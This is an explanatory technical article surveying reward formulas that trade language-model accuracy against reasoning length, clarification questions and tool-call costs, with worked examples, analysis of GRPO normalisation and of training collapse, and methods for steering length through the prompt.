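# Controlling the trade-off between accuracy and length or interaction cost in language models

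## What is being traded, and how is it written as a reward?

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It can often answer more accurately if it reasons at length before replying, writes a fuller reply, uses a tool such as web search, or asks the user a question first. Each of these takes money, time or attention, so developers have to decide how much a gain in accuracy is worth. The right balance differs between users, so researchers have looked for ways to make the trade-off adjustable instead of building one setting into each model.

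Suppose someone asks an assistant what year the first Harry Potter came out in the US. They could mean the book, which came out there in 1998, or the film, which came out in 2001. The assistant can guess that they mean the book and reply "1998". It can first ask whether they mean the book or the film, which is a *clarification question*, asked before answering to find out what the user meant. Or it can give both years and label each, which is a *multi-answer*, one reply that lists several readings of a question and answers each. The example comes from the prompts in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trains an assistant to choose among these three replies.

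A model in this setting is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or output in a given situation. Given the Harry Potter question, a policy might guess 60% of the time, ask 30% of the time and list both years the remaining 10%. A *rollout* is one complete sampled response or conversation: the person's question, the assistant's "book or film?", the reply "the film", and the answer "2001". A scoring program then gives the rollout a number, the *reward*. *Reinforcement learning* is training on those numbers. The developer samples many rollouts from the current policy, scores them, adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable, then repeats the process with the adjusted model. Training does not penalise a cost that the scoring formula omits, so the developer needs to know which costs there are.

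### Four costs, and who bears them

*Reasoning tokens* are text that a model generates to work through a problem before it replies. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, shows a sample response with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning that the customer never sees but pays for at the ordinary output rate. Harder problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's output at $40 per million tokens, or 4 cents per thousand. The business that calls the model through its API (the interface through which software sends requests) pays that bill, and the user has to wait while the model reasons. Prices vary widely between models, even within one company. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a million output tokens at $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

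Words in the answer are also output tokens, but their cost hardly matters here. Even at two tokens a word, a fifteen-word reply costs only about a tenth of a cent more than a one-word reply on Claude Fable 5.2. The extra words mainly take up the reader's time, and how much they take depends on the setting. Berant and colleagues point out that a list of readings can be cumbersome on a small screen or in a voice assistant.

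A clarification question costs the company almost nothing but places a considerable burden on the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Value of Information* that an assistant that asks too often risks frustrating people and losing their trust. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model one person who oversees several AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). They apply separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time the person spends answering, and for each period a task remains unfinished. An agent that finds the information itself and withdraws its question before the person gets to it avoids the answering-time penalty but still incurs the one for interruption.

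Questions also differ in how much they burden the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) penalizes each question by one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations, with the same number of questions in both conversations of a pair. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher penalty to be more tiring 75% of the time. This evidence is limited, because there were only two annotators and they read transcripts rather than answering the questions themselves. The result is still plausible, since a request to confirm your only order is more irritating than a request for a decision that only you can make.

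Tool calls, like reasoning, cost the API customer money and make the user wait. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists a price of $10 per 1,000 searches. OpenAI charges the same for web search, and $2.50 per 1,000 calls for searching stored files. Anthropic also bills the text a search returns as input tokens, both during the search and in later turns of the conversation.

An agent can often replace one cost with another, so it matters who bears each. In Wang and colleagues' running example, a purchasing agent lacks a specification that may be in the records of earlier orders. It can search the records, which takes computing time and may fail, or ask the manager, which takes almost no computing time but interrupts the manager. If a company trained such an agent only to reduce its own computing bill, the agent would ask every time.

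### The additive reward, worked through

The simplest way to put costs into training is to subtract them. Berant and colleagues use

R = accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers α and β are *cost coefficients*: they say how much reward a rollout loses per question and per word. R is the *cost-penalised accuracy*. The β term is also a *length penalty*, the general name for any part of a training reward that makes longer outputs worth less. Since everything is in accuracy points, the coefficients work as exchange rates, and α = 20 means that avoiding one question is worth giving up 20 points of accuracy. Reasoning tokens and tool calls do not appear in the formula. A developer who wanted to charge for them would add a term for each, with its own coefficient.

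In this set-up, a second language model plays the user. Its instructions give it one reading of the question, and it picks the relevant part out of the assistant's reply and returns a final answer. The scoring program then measures how far the words of that final answer overlap with the correct one. If the correct answer is "1998", a fifteen-word multi-answer that contains that year can therefore score 100, and its length counts against it only through β.

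Now take the two readings of the Harry Potter question as equally likely. A one-word guess is right half the time, so its expected accuracy is 50. One clarification question followed by a one-word answer gives 100. So does a multi-answer of 15 words, with no question. Putting these into the formula:

- Guess: R = 50 − β
- Ask: R = 100 − α − β
- Multi-answer: R = 100 − 15β

Asking beats guessing when 100 − α − β > 50 − β, which simplifies to α < 50. The multi-answer beats asking when 100 − 15β > 100 − α − β, or 14β < α, meaning that the penalty for its fourteen extra words is smaller than the penalty for the one question. It beats guessing when 100 − 15β > 50 − β, or 14β < 50, so β must be below about 3.6 points per word.

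| α (per question) | β (per word) | Guess | Ask | Multi-answer | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 | Multi-answer |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 93 | 25 | Ask |
| 60 | 5 | 45 | 35 | 25 | Guess |

The assistant has the same information in every row. The first row might describe someone at a desk who reads quickly and dislikes back-and-forth. The second fits a driver listening to a voice assistant, for whom a long answer is much worse than a short exchange. In the third row, both questions and words are heavily penalized, and the best available policy is wrong half the time.

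Berant and colleagues give a general rule. If a clarifying question raises expected accuracy by δ points, asking it is worthwhile when α < δ. If a multi-answer adds m words and raises expected accuracy by δ points, it is worthwhile when β × m < δ. Here δ is 50 and m is 14. The gain δ depends on how unsure the assistant is initially. If the user's question did not include "in the US", a third answer would be possible: 1997, when the book came out in the UK. With three equally likely readings, a guess scores about 33 on average, so a clarifying question that identifies the intended reading is worth asking when α is below about 67. An assistant that is already 90% sure the person means the American book has only 10 points to gain from asking.

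The figure of 50 is an average that no single guess scores. At α = 20 and β = 0.1, a correct guess earns 99.9, more than the multi-answer's 98.5, and a wrong guess earns −0.1. Training the model to imitate the best-scoring rollout would therefore teach it to guess. Berant and colleagues avoid this by averaging the reward over the readings before they pick which kind of reply to train on.

The word count is a forecast too. One of the sample prompts estimates the two-year reply at around 15 words, and the sentence that follows has 19. That four-word error changes the reward by only 0.4 points at β = 0.1, but by 20 points at β = 5. Each question the assistant has already asked lowers the reward of every remaining option by the same α, so it doesn't affect what to do next. The calculation assumes that a second question bothers people exactly as much as the first, which may well be false.

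### Prices and budgets

The coefficients α and β set a fixed penalty for each additional question or word, without limiting how many the model can use. A *budget* is a limit or target on the amount used, such as 1,000 tokens or two questions. Anthropic's web search tool has both a charge per search and a limit. Each search costs one cent, plus the cost of tokens. The max_uses setting limits the number of searches in a turn, and a search beyond the limit produces an error. A failed search counts toward the limit but adds nothing to the bill.

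Penalties and budgets lead to different behaviour. If the assistant has a budget of one question and 20 words for the Harry Potter question, asking and giving the multi-answer both fit within it and both reach an accuracy of 100, so the budget gives no reason to prefer either. Across a large collection of prompts, a penalty of 20 points per question makes the best policy ask only where a question gains more than 20 points. A budget of one question per conversation allows a question everywhere, even where it gains a single point. However, a budget guarantees a limit on questions or words in every conversation, which a penalty cannot.

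A hard cap on tokens can stop a model before it answers. OpenAI lets customers limit the total tokens in a response, including reasoning tokens, and a model can reach the limit while it is still reasoning. The customer then pays for the tokens but may get no visible answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out.

A developer who wants a model to respect budgets unaided has to include the budget in the reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this for agents that work over many turns and see their total and remaining budget at each one. The bluntest method stops the rollout at the limit. A gentler one lets the rollout continue but gives zero reward if it overspends, so success over budget earns no more than failure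 within it. Changing that zero to −1 makes the reward for failing within budget strictly higher than the reward for succeeding over it, which is a strong assumption about what the user wants.

Other versions reintroduce usage penalties. One penalises the agent from its first action, in proportion to the share of the budget it has used, so the penalty per token is four times as large under a budget of 1,000 tokens as under a budget of 4,000. Another learns the penalty for exceeding a given budget during training, and makes it larger the more often the agent's rollouts exceed that budget. The idea comes from constrained optimisation, which often enforces a limit by finding a penalty large enough to keep usage under it. Lamb and colleagues learn a separate penalty for each budget, because a constraint pooled over all of them would let the agent exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying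 well under generous ones.

A developer can combine a penalty with a hard limit. Zhang and colleagues define the agent's goal as task reward minus λ times the user's attention cost, subject to a cap on the number of questions. The penalty gives the agent a reason to ask fewer questions than the cap allows.

### Weights fixed in training and weights stated in the prompt

A developer can choose the reward's coefficients once, before training. *Translate-R1* (2026), a paper on a model that can call a translation tool, compares several ways of penalizing tool use. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the reward for every call, regardless of the outcome. The penalty is the same whether or not the model needs the tool for a given language. Training builds this trade-off into the model, so a user who wants more translation can't adjust it, and a developer who wants a different λ has to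 train again.

*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) gives each action a fixed penalty: 0.12 for asking the user, 0.10 for running code, 0.08 for a web search, and 0.06 for a file search. An overall weight λ applies to the total. The designers set these values in advance and did not estimate them from feedback. Asking the user therefore counts as one and a half web searches, a ratio that would be hard to justify over three or thirty. The ratios also differ from market prices. OpenAI charges four times as much for a web search as for a file search, while the paper's penalty for a web search is only a third higher.

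The alternative is to state the coefficients in the prompt. Berant and colleagues write the reward formula and the current values of α and β into the assistant's instructions, and vary those values during training so that a single model learns how to act at each setting. An application could then send a high β when the user is driving and a low one when the same user is at a desk. A model's *steerability* is the degree to which it changes its behaviour as a stated preference or cost requires.

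The reward also leaves open how to choose its weights. Few people could say how many points of accuracy a question is worth to them, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring α and β from users' behaviour to future work. Because λ differs between users and isn't known in advance, Zhang and colleagues compare agents by reporting reward and attention cost separately, then calculating the λ at which a user would be indifferent between two policies. Users with a higher λ should prefer the agent that asks less.

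A reward can also combine a stated quantity with a fixed weight. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) tell the model to think for N tokens on each mathematics problem. The training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the output is longer or shorter than N. If N is 1,000, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.7. A wrong answer of exactly the requested length scores 0, so a correct answer scores lower than that only if it misses N by more than 3,333 tokens. The user chooses N for each request, but the weight of 0.0003 is fixed during training. Someone who cares much more about correctness than length can ask for a larger N, but can't tell the model to treat N loosely.

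## What does a model learn when long reasoning is penalised?

The simplest way to shorten a model's reasoning is to penalise the length of every rollout with one weight chosen before training, and leave length out of the prompt. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) reports that two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote over 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?", repeating the same few steps. A length penalty can remove that kind of repetition, but it can also teach a model to stop before it has solved a hard problem. The outcome depends on the reward formula, the size of the weight, and a detail of the training algorithm that can give a tiny weight the effect of a large one.

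### Five reward formulas

Papers on reasoning length usually score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Call that score y, and let L be the number of tokens in the response. Plain subtraction, which Su and Cardie (2025) examine in *Thinking Fast and Right*, is

R = y − λL

If λ is 0.0001, then 100 extra tokens reduce the reward by as much as a drop of one percentage point in accuracy. The length penalty applies to both correct and wrong answers.

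Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only correct answers:

R = y × (1 − α f(L))

The function f takes the length of a response, subtracts the average length of the model's other correct responses to the same problem, divides by their standard deviation (a measure of how much the lengths vary), and maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A correct answer of average length loses half of α, and one that is a standard deviation longer loses about 73% of α. Because α is below 1, even a very long correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, which always scores 0.

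Xiang and colleagues' *adaptive length penalty*, or ALP, depends on how often the model solves the problem:

R = y − βL × max(s, 1/K)

Here K is the number of rollouts the model produces for the problem, and s is the share of them that are correct. The weight is β for a problem the model always solves and β/4 for one it solves a quarter of the time. The 1/K is a floor, so the length penalty still applies when every rollout fails.

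Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *AALC*, tie the penalty to the accuracy of the model as a whole:

R = A × y + α × (1 − min(v¹²⁸, L/Lmax))

In this formula, v is the model's accuracy on a held-out set of problems, divided by a target that moves toward the best accuracy so far. A drops from 1 to 0.9 as v rises to 1. When v is 0.95, v¹²⁸ is about 0.001, so the second term is the same for responses of almost any length. When v reaches 1, every extra token lowers the reward. The penalty therefore starts only as accuracy gets close to its target.

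The crudest option is truncation, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) use in *DLER*. A response that exceeds a limit of C tokens scores 0, and any other response scores y. Length therefore has no effect on the score until the response passes the limit, whereas the other four formulas lower the score as length increases.

### Where extra reasoning stops paying

Suppose p(L) is the chance that a model solves a particular problem if it reasons for L tokens. Under plain subtraction the expected reward is p(L) − λL, which is highest where the slope of p equals the weight:

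p′(L) = λ

With a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token, more reasoning raises the expected score as long as the next 100 tokens add more than one percentage point to the chance of success. This threshold is the same for every problem. For someone who values all correct answers equally, this allocates tokens efficiently, since moving them from one problem to another would not raise the total number of correct answers. But on some hard problems, the chance of success never rises by as much as λ per token, so an immediate guess scores best.

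Correct-only penalties change the calculation, because a wrong answer has no reward to lose. In the simplest version a correct answer scores 1 − λL, so the expected reward is p(L) × (1 − λL). Setting the derivative to zero gives

p′(L) = λ p(L) / (1 − λL)

When the penalty removes only a small part of the reward, the right-hand side is close to λp(L). On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, longer reasoning then increases the expected reward if accuracy rises with length at about a tenth of the rate that plain subtraction requires.

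Some invented numbers show the difference, with λ at 0.0001:

| Problem | Tokens | Chance of success | Reward, plain subtraction | Reward, correct-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Easy | 2,000 | 95% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 2% | −0.08 | 0.018 |
| Hard | 4,000 | 10% | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 25% | −0.55 | 0.05 |

Both formulas favour 1,000 tokens on the easy problem. On the hard problem, plain subtraction favours the shortest response available, while the correct-only penalty favours 4,000 tokens.

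The correct-only penalty's extra successes require many more tokens. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens on the hard problem adds 8 points of accuracy, but the extra tokens carry a penalty of 30 points at the stated weight. If λ accurately reflects how a user weighs accuracy against length, plain subtraction matches their preference, and the correct-only penalty uses too many tokens on hard problems. The correct-only penalty suits a developer who wants to cut waste but doesn't trust the weight enough to let the model abandon difficult questions.

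Arora and Zanette's own version is also lenient on problems whose solutions vary widely in length. Near the average length, each extra token lowers the reward by α divided by four times the standard deviation of the lengths. With α at 0.2, that is 0.0001 per token when the standard deviation is 500 tokens and 0.00001 when it is 5,000. The penalty depends on length relative to the average, which falls as the model's responses get shorter. A response of average length still loses half of α, so the pressure to shorten continues however short the responses become.

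ALP leads to nearly the same condition as the correct-only penalty. The solve rate s is computed over the whole group of rollouts, so a single rollout barely changes it, and more reasoning increases the expected reward as long as p′(L) exceeds β × s. Truncation doesn't reward making a response shorter once it fits within the limit. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues' model quickly shortened its responses to fit the limit during training, then gradually lengthened them again to use the available space.

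Results on small open models mostly fit these incentives. After Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter model for only 100 steps, it used about half as many tokens on GSM8K (school word problems) with similar accuracy. It used 30% fewer on the harder MATH set, losing about one point of accuracy, and 16% fewer on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where accuracy rose slightly. ALP roughly halved token use, and the trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before training.

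Penalties that adjust less for difficulty reduce accuracy mainly on hard problems. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a penalty that favours the shorter responses in each group. Average response length over seven mathematics benchmarks dropped from 8,809 tokens to 2,993. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on GSM8K, but from 61.9% to 43.8% on AIME 2024.

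### From short answers to wrong ones

A large enough weight on length makes wrong answers the highest-scoring responses. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward equal to correctness minus λ times the number of tokens, with λ = 0.005. By step 50, its average GSM8K response had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because at that weight saving two tokens offsets the loss of one percentage point of accuracy. On a harder variant of the benchmark, the model began at 15.3% accuracy and 97.3 tokens, for an average reward of about −0.33, so an empty response, with a reward of 0, would have scored higher than its average response.

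The damage can also come late. Su and Cardie trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a length penalty simply subtracted from the reward. For about 100 steps, its responses got much shorter while accuracy fell only slightly, but then both length and accuracy dropped sharply. Wang, Deng and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the early success. Among responses to the same problem, the shorter ones are at first more likely to be correct, so rewarding brevity also tends to reward correctness. This correlation weakened toward zero as training continued, which would explain why a penalty weight that looks harmless early in training can be harmful later. The early correlation doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors, since a model that is stuck will also write more.

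Su and Cardie address this by adjusting the penalty weight λ during training. After each step they raise λ if accuracy is above a reference level and lower it if accuracy is below, but never to less than zero. In their main run λ started at 0.001, when the average response had about 5,000 tokens, so the length penalty on an average response was five times the reward for a correct answer. By around step 100 λ had fallen to zero, and it stayed near there. Responses remained less than half their original length, with accuracy down by less than four points. This suggests that a penalty may only need to be strong briefly.

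### How a tiny weight can act like a large one

Most of these studies train with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to one problem, and the algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has four correct responses with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Under plain subtraction with weight λ = 0.0001, they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If λ is a thousand times smaller, the rewards become 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9997 and 0.9996, but the advantages are exactly the same because the weight cancels out.

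If two of the four responses are wrong, the gap between 1 and 0 accounts for most of the standard deviation, which is about 0.5. An extra 1,000 tokens then changes the advantage by around 0.2 at the larger weight and by 0.0002 at the smaller one. The chosen weight therefore controls the trade-off only in groups with both right and wrong answers. When the answers are all right or all wrong, any positive weight puts full pressure on the model to shorten its responses.

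*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that with rewards of 0 and 1, the size of the update equals the group's standard deviation. This is zero when all responses are right or all are wrong, so those groups don't affect training. Adding a length penalty brings them back into training, but only to make the model's responses shorter. The same magnification affects other fractional rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that when a model is trained to recommend items, a suggestion matching the choice of one person out of 40 can get the same advantage as one matching all 40.

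This probably explains how such small weights have such large effects. Xiang and colleagues set β to one ten-millionth, so even a response that filled the 16,384-token window would be penalised by less than 0.002, yet token use fell by half. Li and colleagues also more than halved response length, with α at one millionth. The cancellation has a limit, because training programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant can outweigh a very small weight. That may be why Li and colleagues found that an α of one ten-millionth no longer shortened responses.

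Groups in which every response is wrong are more worrying. Under plain subtraction, the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage, however small λ is. ALP's lighter penalty on hard problems also loses its effect here, because its floor of 1/K leaves a small penalty that is magnified when divided by the standard deviation. Penalising only correct answers avoids this, because all the wrong answers score 0 and the group has no effect. Arora and Zanette also use an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation, so their α keeps its intended size.

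### Collapse, rebound and the choice of algorithm

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that penalising wrong answers causes the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a bonus for short correct answers. In three runs they also added a length term for wrong answers, at several weights, and all three collapsed. At a weight of only 0.01, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 901. One of the two runs without the term ended at 84.4% accuracy with an average length of 2,255 tokens.

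The other run without it fell to 59.6% with 591 tokens, which weakens the argument considerably. That run collapsed about as fast as the run with a weight of 0.01, and the run with the largest weight, 0.10, held up longest. The printed formula also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, but the explanation depends on the opposite. The experiment better supports another conclusion that Lee and colleagues draw, which is that a fixed bonus for short correct answers can cause a collapse by itself.

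Responses can also get longer again under a length penalty. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3 models with the reward y − L/Lmax, a harsh penalty under which a correct answer of maximum length scores no better than an instant wrong one. Qwen3-4B at first became more concise without losing accuracy. Its average length then began to rise, mainly because its incorrect responses were getting longer, even though nothing in the reward favours long wrong answers. The researchers conjecture that continued pressure damages the model's ability to carry a solution through to the end, making more of its responses incoherent, but they don't test this. Anyone training with such a penalty should therefore track the lengths of right and wrong answers separately, since the overall average can fall during a collapse and rise during a different kind of failure.

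Liu and colleagues mainly attribute the loss of accuracy to the training algorithm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with truncation, the simplest of the penalties. When the limit is well below the model's usual length, many good solutions score 0, and early in training nearly half of the problems had no successful response among 16. Under GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. When they divided advantages by the standard deviation over the whole batch of problems, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and reached roughly three points more than GRPO at a similar length.

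Two further changes recovered the remaining lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues loosened GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, which mostly affected rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that often open a new line of reasoning. They also discarded groups in which all responses scored 0 or all scored 1. Without this step, easy problems came to dominate training, and the model settled at around 2,000 tokens although the length limit was 4,000. The full method cut length by over 70% with no loss of accuracy.

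Liu and colleagues tried more elaborate penalties with the same recipe, but these only moved the model along the *Pareto frontier*, the set of operating points at which accuracy cannot rise without cost rising too. None improved the frontier itself. If this holds generally, much of the accuracy loss from length penalties in earlier papers was avoidable.

### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

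So far p(L) has risen with length, but more reasoning can also make a model less accurate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tested this in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* by training three small models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. On the DeepSeek model, they compared two versions of training without a length penalty with three methods for shortening responses, including Arora and Zanette's penalty and ALP. On the Qwen models, they compared one unpenalised version with ALP. Varying the strength of each method produced models with very different average response lengths but otherwise matched training. They tested all the models on four mathematics benchmarks, and the DeepSeek model on two coding benchmarks as well.

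As average response length increased, accuracy often rose to a peak, then levelled off or declined. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best ALP setting scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while the model with no length penalty scored 19.5% at over 12,000. On the DeepSeek model, the peak appeared on all four mathematics benchmarks under every shortening method. Cut-off answers don't explain the peak, because it persisted when Nohara and colleagues doubled the response limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens.

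The general pattern has exceptions. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, both Qwen models kept improving up to the greatest lengths in the experiment, so the best length seems to depend on the difficulty of the problems. On the other benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B did about as well with no penalty as its best penalised version did. The pattern is more convincing than the 5.2-point gap on AIME 2024, which amounts to about one and a half of that benchmark's 30 problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

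To find out why accuracy falls, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and measured mode accuracy, the share of problems on which the most common answer (the *mode*) is correct. Mode accuracy kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy had stopped rising or begun to fall. Meanwhile, in the longest-reasoning models, a growing share of answers differed from the mode.

An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a concise model answers problem A correctly in all 10 attempts, but gets problem B right only 3 times out of 10 and gives the same wrong answer 5 times. Its ordinary accuracy is 65% and its mode accuracy is 50%. A model that reasons for longer gets A right 7 times and B right 5 times, with its errors scattered over many different answers. Its ordinary accuracy is lower, at 60%, but its mode accuracy is 100%. The concise model is therefore better for a single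 attempt, while the longer-reasoning model is better for a majority vote over ten attempts.

If a model's responses are already longer than the length at which its accuracy peaks, the first cuts in length leave accuracy unchanged or raise it, because the length penalty and the accuracy reward both favour shorter responses. He et al. found that this depends on the problem. They sorted questions by how often the original model solved them. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions it solved less than a quarter or more than three-quarters of the time. On the rest, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and lower for shorter or longer ones. After training with their short reward, accuracy rose on a notable share of the questions that the original model had solved between a quarter and half of the time. This counts against ALP's assumption that a lower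 solve rate calls for more reasoning.

Accuracy also depends on which tokens a model learns to leave out, not just on average length. Wang, Deng and colleagues compared an ordinary length penalty with a method that leaves length out of the reward and more strongly reinforces the shortest correct response in each group. Both versions of Qwen3-4B averaged about 4,700 tokens, but the one trained with the penalty scored 66.3% across the seven benchmarks and the other scored 71.3%.

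### A recipe from a released model

Developers of released models now combine several of these ideas. The Nanbeige LLM Lab at Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company, describes its approach in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026). For each problem, the lab collects correct responses from earlier versions of the model and takes their median length as a budget, b. The reward is then

R = task reward − α × s × (L − b) / (Lmax − b)

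where s is the share of the current group that is fully correct. A response within budget has no penalty. Suppose α is 0.5, the budget is 10,000 tokens and the maximum is 50,000. A correct response of 30,000 tokens loses 0.225 on a problem the model solves 90% of the time, and 0.025 on one it solves 10% of the time. With α below 1, a correct answer always beats a wrong one when the task reward is 0 or 1.

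The design avoids two of the problems above. When every response fails, s is zero, so there is no length difference for the algorithm to magnify. Because the budget is fixed, the pressure to shorten responses ends once they fit within it, whereas a penalty based on the current average length would continue that pressure indefinitely. Training also alternates between phases with and without the penalty to preserve exploration. The lab reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens on six benchmarks, but it measured this after all its stages of reinforcement learning, so the contribution of the length penalty is unclear.

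In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues at ServiceNow (2026) isolated the effect of adjusting a length penalty for difficulty. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model twice with the same data and algorithm. One version had a fixed penalty on responses close to the length limit. The other scaled that penalty by the problem's solve rate for correct answers and kept it at full strength for wrong ones. On AIME 2025, the original model scored 73.3% with 16,600 tokens, the fixed-penalty version scored 71.7% with 11,100, and the scaled-penalty version scored 78.3% with 11,300.

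This result is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' view that the form of the penalty hardly matters, but it doesn't refute that view, because the test had only 30 problems and the standard deviation between repeated evaluations was 2.8 points. The result also shows that a model can train successfully with a penalty on wrong answers, at least when the penalty applies only near the limit.

### Effects outside mathematics

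Nearly all this training uses problems whose answers a program can check, which leaves open whether brevity harms performance on other tasks. The closest evidence on factual accuracy comes from tests of knowledge. In Pardinas and colleagues' experiment, the fixed penalty cut average length on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 10,500 tokens to 4,500, with accuracy almost unchanged at 68.9%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.6%. The scaled penalty raised both scores slightly above the original model's. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports minimal losses on science, commonsense, coding and long-document tasks after training only on mathematics.

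Li and colleagues' results are more mixed. Compared with training on correctness alone, their penalty lowered GPQA accuracy from 32.3% to 30.0% in one 7-billion-parameter model and raised it from 32.3% to 37.9% in another. They also found that the shortened responses left out some explanation that helps readers follow the reasoning. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) report that a model trained to reason less gave up to 21.7% more harmless responses on safety tests. But their method also inserts a sentence to tell the model that it has finished thinking, so the length penalty may not be the cause.

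GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests, so they don't measure how often a model states falsehoods in free text, or its *calibration*, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Few studies directly measure how shortening affects either. The reward formulas give some reason for concern, because an honest "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer both count as incorrect. If the length penalty is simply subtracted from the score for correctness, the shorter of the two gets the higher reward.

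## How can one model be trained to follow many different length settings?

The models in the previous section each learned one trade-off between accuracy and length. To offer ten trade-offs that way, a developer would have to train, store and serve ten models. Training one model on all the settings together takes fewer resources. For each training example, the training program picks a setting at random, writes it into the prompt, and uses the same setting to calculate the reward. After training, a user changes the model's behaviour by changing the setting in the prompt.

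The length setting has to be in both the prompt and the reward. Suppose the setting is a length penalty λ, equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0003 per token, and the reward is y − λL, with y for correctness and L for length as before. If the prompt leaves λ out, the model can't adjust its length to the penalty. Its average reward is y − 0.0002L, so it learns a single compromise. If the prompt states λ but the reward always uses 0.0002, adjusting length to the stated λ doesn't increase the reward. The model gets a higher reward by reasoning at length under a low penalty and briefly under a high one only when the prompt and the reward use the same λ.

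In theory, training one model on all the settings need not reduce the reward at any of them, because a policy that responds in the best way to each λ also has the highest average reward over all of them. In practice, the settings share the same parameters, so training at one setting changes behaviour at the others. How much this reduces accuracy has to be measured experimentally.

### An earlier form: sampling the weights of several rewards

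The idea is older than its use on reasoning length. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, applied it to models that have to satisfy several conflicting rewards, such as one for creativity and one for safety. With two rewards, the model's total is

R = w × R₁ + (1 − w) × R₂

During training, the method samples the weight w on the first reward instead of fixing it, and gives the model the sampled value. A user who cares mostly about the first reward can then set w near 1 without training or maintaining a second model. On two summarisation datasets, the resulting models Pareto-dominated those trained with earlier multi-objective methods, meaning that they did at least as well on every reward and better on at least one.

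Cost-penalised accuracy is a special case of a weighted sum of rewards, where the first reward is accuracy and the second is negative length. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so w × accuracy − (1 − w) × length is equivalent to accuracy − ((1 − w)/w) × length. For example, a weight of 0.8 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.25 per unit of length. Methods for reasoning models differ from this mainly in the prompt, which may contain a number of tokens, a label or an effort level instead of a weight.

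### L1: asking for a number of tokens

Aggarwal and Welleck published L1, the model that thinks for a requested number of tokens, in March 2025. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters that its developers had already trained to reason about mathematics, and used 40,000 problems with known answers. To each problem they added the sentence "Think for N tokens", with N drawn uniformly from 100 to 4,000. The model then wrote a group of responses, and each received the reward described earlier, which in symbols is

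R = y − α × |N − L|

with α = 0.0003. They trained for 700 steps with GRPO and called the result L1-Exact.

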